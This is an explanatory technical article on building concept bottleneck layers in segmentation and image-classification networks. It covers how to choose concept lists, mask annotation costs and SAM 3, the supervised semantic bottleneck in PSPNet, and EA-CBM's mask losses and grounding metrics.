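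FunnyBirds is unusual because its concept list is complete by design. Each class combines five parts, chosen from four beaks, three eyes, four feet, nine tails and six wings. That allows 4 × 3 × 4 × 9 × 6 = 2,592 birds, of which 50 serve as classes. Good results on FunnyBirds show that a bottleneck can learn its concepts, but not that a hand-picked list would be enough for street scenes, where nobody knows the complete list.

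### Choosing a list for another task

Losch and colleagues give no general recipe, but their choices and those of the dataset builders suggest one:

1. **Write down what distinguishes each pair of output classes.** The 19 Cityscapes classes make 171 pairs, so it makes sense to start with the ones that the host network confuses. Some pairs differ in their surroundings. A rider has the same body parts as a pedestrian, so the list needs something like a saddle or a handlebar, and the layer has to keep its maps so that later layers can see the torso above the saddle.
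2. **Remove the classes themselves.** This includes synonyms, and parts so specific to one class that recognising them amounts to recognising the class.
3. **Check that masks exist in similar pictures.** It's worth looking at a sample for each concept, and finding out whether an unmarked pixel means "absent" or "not checked".
4. **Merge concepts that overlap.** "Head" and "eye" cover some of the same pixels. Losch and colleagues train all parts together with one label per pixel, so at those pixels the two concepts compete.
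5. **Drop concepts that are too rare or too small.** Yan and colleagues required a PACO-LVIS part to appear on at least 50 objects in the training and validation data and 10 in the test data. For Pascal-Part, they required 20 training objects. These numbers look like rules of thumb. The lower limit on size depends on the layer's grid. Yan and colleagues' network divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 16 by 16 cells, so anything smaller than 14 by 14 pixels can't fill even one cell.
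6. **Fix the list before training.** Yan and colleagues set their selection rules in advance and based them only on the annotations. Someone who keeps adjusting the list until test accuracy rises can no longer use that accuracy to judge it.

Flaws in a concept list are often visible before any training. An output class may have no concept of its own, as with traffic signs above, or two classes may share all their concepts. Losch and colleagues found that a simple classifier applied to the channels gave better confidence estimates for classes that had associated concepts. Two concepts may also have masks that cover nearly the same pixels, as "rubber" and "wheel" might in street scenes, and their channels would then be nearly identical.

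Other problems appear only after training. With 86 concepts, Losch and colleagues got almost the same pixel accuracy from irrelevant concepts as from relevant ones. Later layers can evidently extract the information needed for street scenes from channels with unrelated names, if there are enough channels. High accuracy with a long list is therefore weak evidence that the concepts were well chosen. Training a second network on an irrelevant list of the same length is a useful check, because a small gap in accuracy between the two would suggest that the names matter little to the result.

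### What masks cost

If no collection has the right concepts in the right kind of picture, someone has to make new masks. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) measured how long this takes. Annotators marked everything in a picture that matched a phrase for a specific kind of food or drink. By hand, this took an average of 236 seconds when the concept was in the picture and 71 seconds when it wasn't. In the fastest set-up, a model proposed the masks, other models checked them, and people corrected only what failed the check, which cut the averages to 152 and 6 seconds.

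Most of the time saved is on concepts absent from the picture, which helps when the list of concepts is long. Suppose a picture shows 10 of 70 concepts. Labelling it by hand would take 10 × 236 + 60 × 71 = 6,620 seconds, or nearly two hours. With the models' help, it would take 10 × 152 + 60 × 6 = 1,880 seconds, or about half an hour. Both figures are probably too high for street scenes, because the annotators had to look up unfamiliar foods, and few people would need to look up common street objects such as wheels.

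One can also label fewer images. Yan and colleagues got most of the benefit of masks for their image classifiers with masks on only 5% of the training images, which for MonuMAI meant 53 photographs.

### Masks from SAM 3

Meta's SAM 3 proposed the masks. Given a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", it marks every matching object in a picture. If it worked well enough for parts and materials, it could produce all the masks from a typed list of 70 concepts, without human annotators.

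Carion and colleagues tested SAM 3 on a benchmark with a large, open vocabulary. Their main score multiplies two measures. The first is how well the model decides whether a concept is in the picture, as a correlation from −1 to 1. The second is how well its masks match the correct ones when the concept is there, from 0 to 100. SAM 3 scored 0.82 on presence and 65.9 on masks, for a combined score of 54. The best earlier system they tested scored about 25, and human annotators scored 73.

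People score well below 100 partly because short phrases are ambiguous. Carion and colleagues give the example of "mirror", which may or may not include the frame. Collections with a fixed vocabulary reduce this problem by defining each class carefully. Anyone who writes a new concept list needs such definitions too, whether people or a model will draw the masks.

On Cityscapes, SAM 3 reached a task mIoU of 65.2% without training on that dataset, while the PSPNet that Losch and colleagues trained on it reached 77.6%. SAM 3's result is impressive for a model that works from class names alone, but it covers whole objects and surfaces such as cars and roads, and gives little evidence of how well the model segments parts such as headlights or materials such as brick. On the finer set of 847 ADE classes, its task mIoU was only 13.8%. Carion and colleagues also report that it struggles with specialised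 concepts, such as aircraft types and medical terms, and with unusual kinds of image, such as thermal ones.

A concept list creates a further difficulty, because SAM 3 handles each phrase separately. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoCo-SAM3*, found that masks for different phrases often overlap and that their scores are not comparable, so it's unclear which phrase should win a disputed pixel. Synonyms can also produce different masks. Their remedy needs no retraining. For every pixel $x$ and concept $c$, they compute

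$$S_c(x) = \log\frac{P_c(x)}{1-P_c(x)} + \lambda \log \pi_c(x) + z_c$$

and give the pixel to the concept with the highest score. $P_c(x)$ is SAM 3's own probability that the pixel belongs to the concept, and $z_c$ is its score for the concept being in the picture at all. The new term is $\pi_c(x)$, which compares the image features at that pixel with the names of all the candidate concepts and divides a total of 1 among them. The weight λ is 0.7.

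Suppose SAM 3 gives a pixel a probability of 0.8 for "bus wheel" and 0.7 for "car wheel", $z_c$ is the same for both, and the comparison of names gives 0.2 for "bus wheel" and 0.8 for "car wheel". Without $z_c$, the scores are 1.39 − 1.13 = 0.26 for "bus wheel" and 0.85 − 0.16 = 0.69 for "car wheel", so the pixel is assigned to "car wheel".

In Chen and colleagues' tests, this comparison raised SAM 3's task mIoU on Cityscapes from 62.3% to 67.9%, and combining several synonyms per class raised it to 70.7%. For a concept list, it would make sense to compare parts only with parts and materials only with materials, since a pixel can correctly be labelled both "wheel" and "metal".

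SAM 3 can also draw a precise mask for the wrong concept, which is more worrying for a concept bottleneck. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) describes a test with 2,146 edited pictures. The edits change an object's surface appearance, surroundings or material but keep its outline. Each picture comes with a phrase that correctly describes the edited object and a misleading one. SAM 3 and similar models often produced accurate masks for the misleading phrase, apparently because they responded to a conspicuous feature rather than the whole description. A channel trained on such masks could learn the same mistake and still score well against other masks from the same model. At least the masks used for testing should therefore come from people.

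Some evidence suggests that machine-made masks are good enough for training. Carion and colleagues kept all food and drink pictures out of SAM 3's training, then added them back with three kinds of mask: unchecked masks from the model, masks checked by other models, and masks checked and corrected by people. The unchecked masks helped only a little. The model-checked masks did slightly worse than the human-checked ones at first but caught up as the data grew, as long as the training also included high-quality masks from other domains. They trained a segmentation model, though, and the result may not carry over to a bottleneck channel, which has far fewer weights to average out errors.

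Concept models have so far made more limited use of machine-made regions. Yan and colleagues describe an earlier bottleneck, VLG-CBM, that uses boxes from an automatic detector to decide which concepts a picture contains. Their own method trains its concept maps on human annotations, and in November 2026 they still described automatically generated regions as a possible way to reduce the annotation work.

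## Training a named layer in a segmentation network

Losch and colleagues turned their 70 concepts into a layer of a network that could already segment street scenes, and called the layer a supervised semantic bottleneck (SSB). They trained it to recognise the concepts, then retrained all the later layers to use only the concept scores.

### The host networks

The two host networks were PSPNet and MS-OCRNet, a newer network that processes the image at several scales. Both contain ResNet-101, a convolutional network whose layers are grouped into blocks, and the blocks into stages. Each block adds its input $x$ to the output $F(x)$ of its convolutions, so $B(x) = F(x) + x$.

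PSPNet adds a pyramid module after the last stage. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2016) designed it in *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network* because earlier networks ignored the wider scene; one had labelled a boat on a river "car". The module averages the channels over the whole picture and within each region of 2 by 2, 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 grids. It reduces each of the four results to a quarter of the original number of channels and appends them to the original maps. Stage 5 has 2,048 channels, so the module outputs 2,048 + 4 × 512 = 4,096 channels.

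Losch and colleagues first trained both hosts on Cityscapes in the ordinary way, reaching a task mIoU of 77.6% for PSPNet and 79.6% for MS-OCRNet. One can write such a host as a chain of functions,

$$f_{\text{host}}(x_0) = (f_{\text{stage-}L} \circ \dots \circ f_{\text{stage-}2} \circ f_{\text{stage-}1})(x_0),$$

where $x_0$ is the photograph, ∘ means that the function on the right runs first, and the last "stages" include the pyramid module and the final classifier.

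### Inserting the layer

The bottleneck goes between two stages. It consists of two 1×1 convolutions side by side, one for the 59 parts and one for the 11 materials. A 1×1 convolution looks at one grid position at a time. It takes the list $x_i$ of all the host's channel values at that position and computes one weighted sum per concept. Joining the two sets of results gives 70 scores:

$$f_{\text{SSB}}(x_i) = \text{concat}\big(W_{\text{parts}}\,x_i + b_{\text{parts}},\; W_{\text{mat}}\,x_i + b_{\text{mat}}\big).$$

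The output is 70 activation maps on the same grid as the host's own maps. Each concept score is a weighted combination of host channels, much like those Fong and Vedaldi learned in Net2Vec. Here, however, the later layers have to use these scores.

Those later layers expect the host's original number of channels. One solution is an extra layer that expands the 70 scores again. Losch and colleagues decided against this, because an extra layer might make the network more powerful, and that was not their aim. They replaced the first convolution of the next stage with one that accepts 70 inputs. With a hat marking the altered stage, the new network is

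$$f_{\text{SSB-net}}(x_0) = (f_{\text{stage-}L} \circ \dots \circ \hat f_{\text{stage-}(i+1)} \circ f_{\text{SSB}} \circ f_{\text{stage-}i} \circ \dots \circ f_{\text{stage-}1})(x_0).$$

Placing the layer between stages matters because of the blocks' additions. If the 70 channels sat among the convolutions inside a block, the block would still add its unaltered input to the result, and the information could bypass the bottleneck. No such path runs from one stage to the next. (In a standard ResNet, the first block of a stage also has a convolution on the path that carries its input forward, so that one needs resizing too.)

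The new layer is small. After stage 4, the host has 1,024 channels. The parts need 1,024 × 59 weights and 59 constants, or 60,475 parameters, and the materials need 1,024 × 11 + 11 = 11,275. Together that makes 71,750. The other positions that Losch and colleagues tried give these sizes:

| Position of the bottleneck | Host | Input channels | Parameters for 70 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 3 | both | 512 | 35,910 |
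| After stage 4 | both | 1,024 | 71,750 |
| After stage 5 | MS-OCRNet | 2,048 | 143,430 |
| After the pyramid module | PSPNet | 4,096 | 286,790 |

The next stage also shrinks. The first convolution of stage 5 has 1,024 × 512 = 524,288 weights in a standard ResNet-101, but 35,840 with 70 inputs.

### Two phases of training

In phase 1, only the bottleneck learns, using the part and material masks of Broden+. Let $z_k$ be the score of part $k$ at a pixel whose correct part is $c$. The loss there is the cross-entropy

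$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{parts}} = -\log \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{59} e^{z_k}},$$

and the materials have a loss of the same form over their 11 scores. The fraction is the softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The loss is near 0 when the correct concept gets almost the whole total. The parameters that change in this phase are

$$\theta_1 = \{W_{\text{parts}}, b_{\text{parts}}, W_{\text{mat}}, b_{\text{mat}}\}.$$

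Phase 2 returns to Cityscapes and its 19 classes. The bottleneck and all stages before it stay fixed, and the parameters that change are those of everything after it:

$$\theta_2 = \Theta(\hat f_{\text{stage-}(i+1)}) \cup \Theta(f_{\text{stage-}(i+2)}) \cup \dots \cup \Theta(f_{\text{stage-}L}),$$

where Θ stands for all the parameters of a function. With the bottleneck after stage 4 of PSPNet, these are stage 5, the pyramid module and the final classifier.

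| | Host | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Cityscapes | Broden+ | Cityscapes |
| What learns | whole network | bottleneck | everything after the bottleneck |
| Epochs (passes through the images) | 200 | 5 | 60 |
| Starting learning rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. In all three runs it falls towards zero as $(1 - t/T)^{0.9}$, where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the total number of steps, so halfway through it is 54% of its starting value. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero and is ten times stronger in phase 1. Losch and colleagues do not explain why, but strong decay is a common precaution when some labels have few examples. The low learning rate in phase 2 makes sense because most of the later layers already work well and only have to adapt to new inputs.

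PSPNet's original training also used a second classifier after stage 4 to help the early layers learn. In the first version of their method, from 2019, Losch and colleagues left this classifier out when they retrained the later layers. It would be useless with a bottleneck after stage 4, because every layer it could train is frozen.

### From a wheel to the label "car"

Suppose a training picture of 713 by 713 pixels shows a parked car. PSPNet's deep maps have an eighth of the picture's resolution, so after stage 4 the grid is about 90 by 90 and each position stands for a patch of roughly 8 by 8 pixels. Take a position on the front wheel. The host has 1,024 numbers there. To keep the arithmetic short, pretend that it has three, with values (3, 1, 0), and that the bottleneck has six concepts with these invented weights:

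| Concept | Weights | Constant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car wheel | (2, 1, −1) | −1 | 6 |
| Car door | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 2 |
| Person's foot | (1, −2, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| Rubber | (2, 0, −1) | −1 | 5 |
| Metal | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 4 |
| Skin | (−1, 0, 3) | 0 | −3 |

During phase 1, the softmax turns the three part scores into 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. If the mask marks a car wheel here, the loss is −log 0.976, or about 0.02, and the weights hardly change. Among the materials, rubber gets 0.73 and metal 0.27. If the label is "rubber", the loss is 0.31, so training raises the score for rubber and lowers the one for metal. A wheel has a metal rim inside a rubber tyre, so it is reasonable for both materials to get some probability.

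After training, the later layers receive only the raw scores (6, 2, 1, 5, 4, −3) from this position. If they only added up the scores that suit each class, "car" would get 6 + 2 + 4 = 12 from wheel, door and metal, and "person" would get 1 − 3 = −2 from foot and skin. But stage 5 and the pyramid module also use the scores at other positions, so a row of high door scores next to the wheel would make "car" more likely. PSPNet then enlarges its grid of class scores to the picture's size, and the pixels of the wheel get the label "car".

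### Parts and materials in separate groups

Losch and colleagues used separate losses for parts and materials because one pixel can have both kinds of label. With a single softmax over all 70 scores, the probabilities would have to sum to 1, so raising the score for "rubber" would lower the probability of "car wheel", and vice versa. In the example, the probability of "car wheel" would fall from 0.976 to 0.65 even though the evidence for a wheel is unchanged.

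The part and material labels also come from different source collections, so most pictures can train only one group. Xiao and colleagues, who trained a much larger network on all of Broden+, drew each batch from a single source and updated only the layers that source had labels for. They did this because mixing sources would leave each task fewer examples per step, which can make its updates noisier.

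Training 70 separate yes-or-no detectors instead would let "head" and "eye" both be active on an eye, which a shared softmax discourages. But training a yes-or-no detector requires labels that show where its concept is absent, and Broden+ often doesn't provide them.

### Why the layer is frozen

The Cityscapes loss has no term that keeps a channel matched to its name. As in the rotation experiment, the next layer could undo any reversible mixing of the scores and give the same final labels. If phase 2 could change the bottleneck's weights, the wheel channel could therefore slowly turn into a mixture of scores without lowering task mIoU.

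The earlier stages have to stay fixed along with these weights. The weights for "car wheel" apply to particular host channels, and if those channels came to respond to something else, the meaning of the score would change too.

Another way to keep the names in place is to train everything at once, with one loss for the concepts and another for the task. Losch and colleagues considered this in 2019 but set it aside because the losses would need careful balancing. Their worry seems fair, since Koh and colleagues, in their image classifiers, weighted the concept loss relative to the task loss at 1 for knee x-rays and 0.01 for birds.

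Joint training also faced a practical obstacle on street scenes, because Cityscapes has no masks for the concepts. Training would have to alternate between the two collections, with no guarantee that concepts learned on one would transfer to the other. In *Semantic Bottleneck Layers*, a short version of their work, Losch, Fritz and Schiele give this lack of masks as their reason for keeping the host fixed.

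Once the layer is frozen, the wheel detector can't change, even if a slightly different one would improve the later stages. Researchers still train in this order. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes an image classifier with a frozen host, a concept layer trained on top of it, and a simple classifier trained last.

### Raw scores or softmax

Phase 1 uses the softmax only to compute the loss. It would seem natural to pass the softmax values on as well, since a wheel value of 0.976 is easier to read than a score of 6. Losch and colleagues tried both after PSPNet's pyramid module, training one network each way:

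| What the later layers receive | Task mIoU |
|---|---|
| Raw scores | 74.7% |
| Softmax values | 43.0% |

Each result comes from a single run, but a gap of almost 32 points is too large to be chance. The paper reports the drop without explaining it. A likely cause is that the softmax pushes weak scores close to zero. In the wheel example, the door's score of 2 becomes 0.018, and with 59 parts in the group most values would be even smaller. Traffic signs and fences have no parts on the concept list, so the later layers may have only faint patterns across many channels to recognize them by. The softmax also removes the overall level of the scores. Part scores of (−2, −6, −7), which might come from a surface that resembles none of the three parts, give exactly the same values as (6, 2, 1).

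Koh and colleagues saw a milder effect of the same kind. When their bird classifier received concept probabilities instead of raw scores, its error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspected that squashing the scores to between 0 and 1 made training harder.

A softmax does not harm every bottleneck. Losch and colleagues also built layers without concept labels, whose channels learn from the segmentation task itself. At the same point in PSPNet, two softmax groups of ten channels reached 75.4%, even with only the top channel of each group active at any position. Training could adapt those channels to the later layers. The harm seems to come from combining a softmax with concepts fixed in advance.

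The softmax made each channel respond more consistently, but AUiC, the score for how well the channels match named concepts, fell to a third.

Raw scores are harder to interpret in one respect, because training fixes only the differences between them. Adding 10 to all 59 part scores at a pixel would leave the phase 1 loss unchanged, so a score of 6 has no meaning by itself. For their 2019 plots of individual errors, Losch and colleagues rescaled every channel by its mean and spread over the Cityscapes validation images. Raw scores can also carry information that no concept name covers. This trade-off has since appeared in other models. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) tested several supervised bottlenecks in *CBM-Bench* and found that soft concepts leak more information about the answer than hard ones, while hard ones often reduce accuracy and are difficult to train.

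### Faults to expect

Task mIoU does not reliably reveal a badly trained concept channel, because the later layers can compensate for the error during phase 2. If the skin channel is consistently active on orange plastic, for example, those layers can learn to use it to detect orange plastic. Finding such errors requires looking at the channel's maps, preferably next to the masks.

The most likely fault in this set-up comes from the difference between Broden+, which consists largely of indoor scenes, animals and everyday photographs, and the street scenes used to train the host. This affects both phases. In phase 1, a host trained on German streets has to produce useful features for bedrooms, and in phase 2, a layer trained on bedrooms has to work on streets. The typical sign is a channel that follows its masks well on held-out Broden+ pictures but badly on street scenes. For example, the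 skin channel was active at more than four standard deviations above its mean on construction beacons, probably because of their colour.

There is good evidence that this kind of layer learns incidental patterns from its training images. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, studied concept detectors that are also single 1×1 convolutions on a frozen network. They pasted cut-out objects of more than 50 kinds onto new backgrounds. Across seven networks, the detectors often depended on the background, and some did worse on road scenes. The concepts were whole objects, so concepts for parts may behave differently, but a car wheel concept learned from car advertisements could easily have the same problem.

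Retraining the detectors on pictures with random backgrounds, as Schwalbe and colleagues did, can also help locate the cause of the fault. If the fault disappears, it came from the concept pictures. If it remains, the host network's own features probably depend on the background, and no choice of concept pictures will fix that.

Losch and colleagues labelled 40 part-level concepts in 100 Cityscapes images to check their channels on real streets, which is enough for testing but not for training. Meletis, Wen and colleagues (2020) separately added part labels for selected Cityscapes classes in *Cityscapes-Panoptic-Parts and PASCAL-Panoptic-Parts datasets for Scene Understanding*. Training on those labels would remove the shift between image sets for the parts they cover. It would also make joint training possible, since the same image would have both part and class labels.

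A channel can also fail on Broden+ itself. The bottleneck can only combine features the frozen host already computes, so if those features don't separate tile from stone, no set of bottleneck weights will. Reading the concept from another depth may help, since colours and textures are usually easiest to find in early layers and complex objects in later ones. Xiao and colleagues read materials from their highest-resolution feature maps and parts from a blend of several depths, whereas an SSB reads both from one depth.

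Some channels respond to more than the part they are named after. Features deep in the network draw on a wide area around each position, and after the pyramid module they include averages over the whole picture. The maps of these channels spread past the outline of the concept. In PSPNet, the channel trained on hair matched the masks for "person" slightly better than those for "hair". Maps for very small parts are likely to stay blank instead, because each position covers 8 by 8 pixels, and a part such as the eye of a pedestrian across the street is smaller than that.

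Two concepts that look alike tend to split their scores. Car wheels and van wheels compete in the same softmax, and on many vehicles both channels will be moderately high. An engineer who looks only at "car wheel" could conclude that the network barely detected the wheel. The sum of the softmax values for all six wheel channels is a better measure of how strongly the network detected it.

A mistake in the code can undo the freezing without warning. For example, many networks keep running averages for batch normalisation, and these can keep changing during phase 2 even when all the weights are fixed. Comparing the 70 maps for a few pictures before and after phase 2 tests for this. If the weights and averages stayed fixed, the maps will be the same up to rounding.

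## Training a named layer in an image classifier

Losch and colleagues' bottleneck passes on whole concept maps, but an image classifier's bottleneck usually passes on one number per concept, and very different maps can produce the same number. For example, if a layer averages each map over a 16 by 16 grid, a response of 25.6 in the one cell that shows a cat's eye adds 25.6/256 = 0.1 to the average, and so does a response of 0.1 in all 256 cells. Both fit the image-level label "eye" equally well, so channels trained only on such labels often respond to the wrong part of the picture.

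Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, blamed the averaging. Their model drops it and scores each learned local pattern at the position where it matches best. Yan and colleagues kept the average in their Evidence-Aligned Concept Bottleneck Model (EA-CBM) and used masks to train the maps being averaged.

### From a map to a class score

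EA-CBM starts from CLIP's image encoder, a vision transformer with 24 blocks. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the encoder produces a 16 by 16 grid with 1,024 numbers at each position $p$, written $F(p)$. Each concept $c$ has a list of weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$, which together form a 1×1 convolution like the one in the SSB. This gives an activation map for the concept, which Yan and colleagues call an evidence map. Its average is the concept's score:

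$$e_c(p) = w_c^{\mathsf T} F(p) + b_c, \qquad z_c = \frac{1}{256}\sum_p e_c(p).$$

The layer has 34 × 1,025 = 34,850 parameters for the 34 concepts of Pascal-Part. Yan and colleagues freeze the first 23 blocks of the encoder and train the last block along with the layer.

A linear classifier then rescales each score by its mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ over the training pictures, and adds up the results with one weight per concept and class:

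$$s_y = \sum_c a_{y,c}\,\frac{z_c - \mu_c}{\sigma_c} + d_y.$$

Here is the calculation for a 2 by 2 grid and two concepts, with invented numbers:

| Concept | Evidence at the four positions | Average | Training mean | Standard deviation | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 6, 2, −1, −3 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ear | −2, −2, −3, −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

If wheel has a value of 1 and ear has a value of −1, a "car" class with weights of 2 for wheel and −1 for ear and a constant of 0.5 scores 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) + 0.5 = 3.5. A "cat" class with weights of −1 for wheel and 3 for ear and no constant scores (−1) × 1 + 3 × (−1) = −4, so the answer is "car".

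Every step is an addition or a rescaling, so an engineer can trace the class score back to a position. The cell with wheel evidence of 6 adds 6/4 = 1.5 to the average, 1.5/2 = 0.75 to the rescaled score and 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 to the score for "car". This simplicity also means the classifier can't use the layout of the evidence, so rearranging the four values wouldn't change its answer.

### Three losses that use the masks

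The image-level labels train each score $z_c$ to be high when the concept is in the image, and the class labels train the final answer. Three more losses use the masks. At each training step, Yan and colleagues pick one annotated concept per image, favouring rare ones, and shrink its mask to the 16 by 16 grid.

Region-filter matching ties the appearance of a region to the right name. It averages the features $F(p)$ inside the mask to get one list of numbers, $r_c$, and compares that list with the weights of every concept whose presence or absence the annotators recorded:

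$$\mathcal L_{\text{match}} = -\log\frac{\exp(\cos(r_c, w_c)/0.12)}{\sum_d \exp(\cos(r_c, w_d)/0.12)}.$$

Suppose the features of a wheel have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the weights for "wheel" and 0.3 with those for "door", and there are no other concepts. The fraction is then 0.84 and the loss 0.17. This loss trains the model to separate the two concepts, which image-level labels do only weakly because most pictures of cars show both wheels and doors.

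A channel could match wheels perfectly and still respond to the road as well. Spatial grounding penalises that. It takes the evidence without its constant, $\tilde e_c = e_c - b_c$, and averages separately over the inside and the outside of the mask:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{grnd}} = \tfrac12\Big[\operatorname{mean}_{\text{in}}\,\text{softplus}(-\tilde e_c/0.2) + \operatorname{mean}_{\text{out}}\,\text{softplus}(\tilde e_c/0.2)\Big],$$

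where softplus($u$) = log(1 + $e^u$) is close to 0 for very negative $u$ and close to $u$ for large positive $u$. Before the halving, evidence of 0.4 costs 0.13 inside the mask and 2.13 outside it. Because the averages are separate, the scroll wheel of a computer mouse that fills two cells counts as much as the other 254 cells together.

A map with its peak in the right place can still depend on the rest of the picture. Each block of a vision transformer mixes information between positions, so the features at a wheel may encode the road beneath it. The third loss, matched perturbations, addresses this. Yan and colleagues replace the concept's region with a mixture of blurred image content and noise, and record the change in the concept's score, $\Delta^{\text{tar}}$. They do the same to control regions of similar size on the same object, such as a door, and record $\Delta^{\text{ctrl}}$.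 The loss, averaged over pictures and controls, is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pert}} = \text{softplus}\big(0.25 - (\Delta^{\text{ctrl}} - \Delta^{\text{tar}})\big) + \tfrac12\,\text{softplus}\big(0.25 + \Delta^{\text{tar}}\big) + \tfrac12\,\psi(\Delta^{\text{ctrl}}),$$

where ψ grows with the size of the change in either direction. The comparison of the two changes rewards a larger fall when the wheel disappears than when the door does. On its own, it would also reward a model whose wheel score rose when the door disappeared. The other terms prevent this by requiring the wheel score to fall without the wheel and to stay put without the door.

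Yan and colleagues use joint training and automate the loss balancing that had deterred Losch and colleagues from it. When a mask loss first affects the network's weights, they compare its gradient with that of the concept loss and fix the mask loss's coefficient so that the ratio is 0.5 for matching, 1 for grounding and 0.25 for perturbations. Halving and doubling these ratios on three datasets changed CTS, their grounding score, by at most one point. After joint training, they freeze the concept layer and refit the linear classifier from scratch, and the finished model needs only an image as input.

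### Scoring where a channel responds

CTS stands for Concept Trustworthiness Score, which comes from Huang and colleagues. For each test picture that shows a concept, they find the position where the evidence is strongest and centre a box of fixed size on it. The picture counts as a hit if the annotated region lies inside the box. If $n_c$ test pictures show concept $c$ and $h_c$ of them are hits, the score is the average hit rate over all $C$ concepts:

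$$\text{CTS} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{h_c}{n_c}.$$

Yan and colleagues use a looser rule, in which a 90-by-90-pixel box only has to touch the annotated region or, for CUB, contain the annotated point. They locate the evidence with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate how much each position raised a score. For EA-CBM, Grad-CAM gives the positive part of the evidence map without its constant.

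They compared EA-CBM with twelve other concept bottlenecks and with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier on CLIP's summary of the whole picture. They also measured how well the concept scores rank pictures, using concept mAP, the mean of the concepts' average precisions. A concept's average precision is 100% if every picture that shows it scores higher than every picture that doesn't. All numbers in the table are percentages.

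| Dataset | Accuracy, linear probe | Accuracy, EA-CBM | Concept mAP, EA-CBM | CTS, EA-CBM | CTS, best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS | 85.5 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 83.2 | 56.0 |
| Pascal-Part | 95.0 | 96.5 | 90.2 | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| MonuMAI | 88.2 | 92.1 | 80.8 | 91.0 | 64.5 |
| FunnyBirds | 78.8 | 94.7 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 88.2 |
| CUB | 84.4 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 98.4 | 56.2 |
| CelebA | 39.1 | 40.9 | 73.2 | 99.9 | 91.3 |

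EA-CBM had the highest CTS and concept mAP on all six, and its accuracy was always within 1.5 points of the best model's. The gap in CTS was widest for small parts. On concepts that filled less than 1% of the image, EA-CBM scored a hit 83.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% to 52.1% for the three other models that Yan and colleagues tested this way.

To find out what the masks contributed, they trained the same architecture without the three mask losses, and again with masks on only some of the training pictures:

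| Dataset | Accuracy, no masks | Accuracy, all masks | CTS, no masks | CTS, masks on 5% | CTS, masks on 25% | CTS, all masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS | 88.6 | 88.3 | 39.9 | 69.2 | 80.3 | 83.6 |
| Pascal-Part | 96.7 | 96.5 | 35.6 | 86.1 | 89.0 | 89.7 |
| MonuMAI | 91.9 | 93.5 | 49.2 | 78.1 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| FunnyBirds | 94.6 | 94.6 | 33.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| CUB | 86.2 | 85.9 | 17.8 | 81.7 | 95.3 | 98.4 |
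| CelebA | 40.9 | 41.2 | 64.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

Without the mask losses, CTS fell by between 35.1 and 80.6 points, while accuracy barely changed. The largest change in accuracy, on MonuMAI, was about five of 321 test photographs, and each setting had only one run. Accuracy is therefore almost no help in detecting when a classifier's concept channels respond in the wrong places.

Most of the improvement came from region-filter matching, which alone raised CTS to between 77.4 and 99.9. The result also weakens Huang and colleagues' explanation, because EA-CBM averages over the whole grid and scores well, while their model doesn't average and reached only 27.6 to 62.9 in these tests. Yan and colleagues had to adapt that model to a different encoder, which may have lowered its scores, but missing supervision seems to matter more than averaging.

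A model trained with masks on 5% of the pictures and image-level concept labels on all of them had a higher CTS than every other model on every dataset. When Yan and colleagues also removed the concept labels from the other 95%, CTS still reached 67.9 to 99.8 and accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of the fully annotated model. But concept mAP fell from 81.5 to 47.2 on MonuMAI and from 88.5 to 78.8 on PACO-LVIS. So a network can learn where to find a column or an arch from a few dozen annotated pictures, but it needs many more to recognise one reliably.

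### How much a high CTS proves

CTS counts many near misses as hits because its 90-pixel window spans 40% of the picture's width. If a part measures 40 by 40 pixels and sits in the middle of the picture, the window touches it whenever the peak falls within 65 pixels of the part's centre both horizontally and vertically. A peak placed at random would do so about 34% of the time (130²/224²). The 35.6 that the model without mask losses scored on Pascal-Part may therefore be little better than chance. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that nearby peaks count and describe CTS as an upper bound on a stricter score that requires the peak to lie inside the region.

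The comparison with other models also gives EA-CBM an advantage, because spatial grounding trains the same map that CTS is computed from, and most of the competitors were trained without masks. The experiment without mask losses is better evidence, since it changes the training but not the architecture, but its measure of success is also close to the training target.

A harder test is to remove a concept's region from the image and see whether the concept's score falls. Yan and colleagues filled the region with a flat colour, then did the same to similar-sized regions elsewhere on the object. On CUB, a model trained with matching and grounding but no perturbations had nearly perfect maps, with a CTS of 98.2. But removing the correct body part lowered the score more than removing other regions did in only 66.6% of cases, almost the same as the 66.3% for a model with no mask losses. So matching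 and grounding had hardly changed what the scores depended on. Adding the perturbation loss raised the 66.6% to 96.1%.

For the complete model, the figure was between 78.2% and 100% across the six datasets. The test is reasonably independent of training because it uses a flat colour instead of blur, though both hide a region. Removing the right region lowered the concept's score by an average of 3.26 standard deviations on one dataset but only 0.20 on another, which is small for a part that has been removed entirely.

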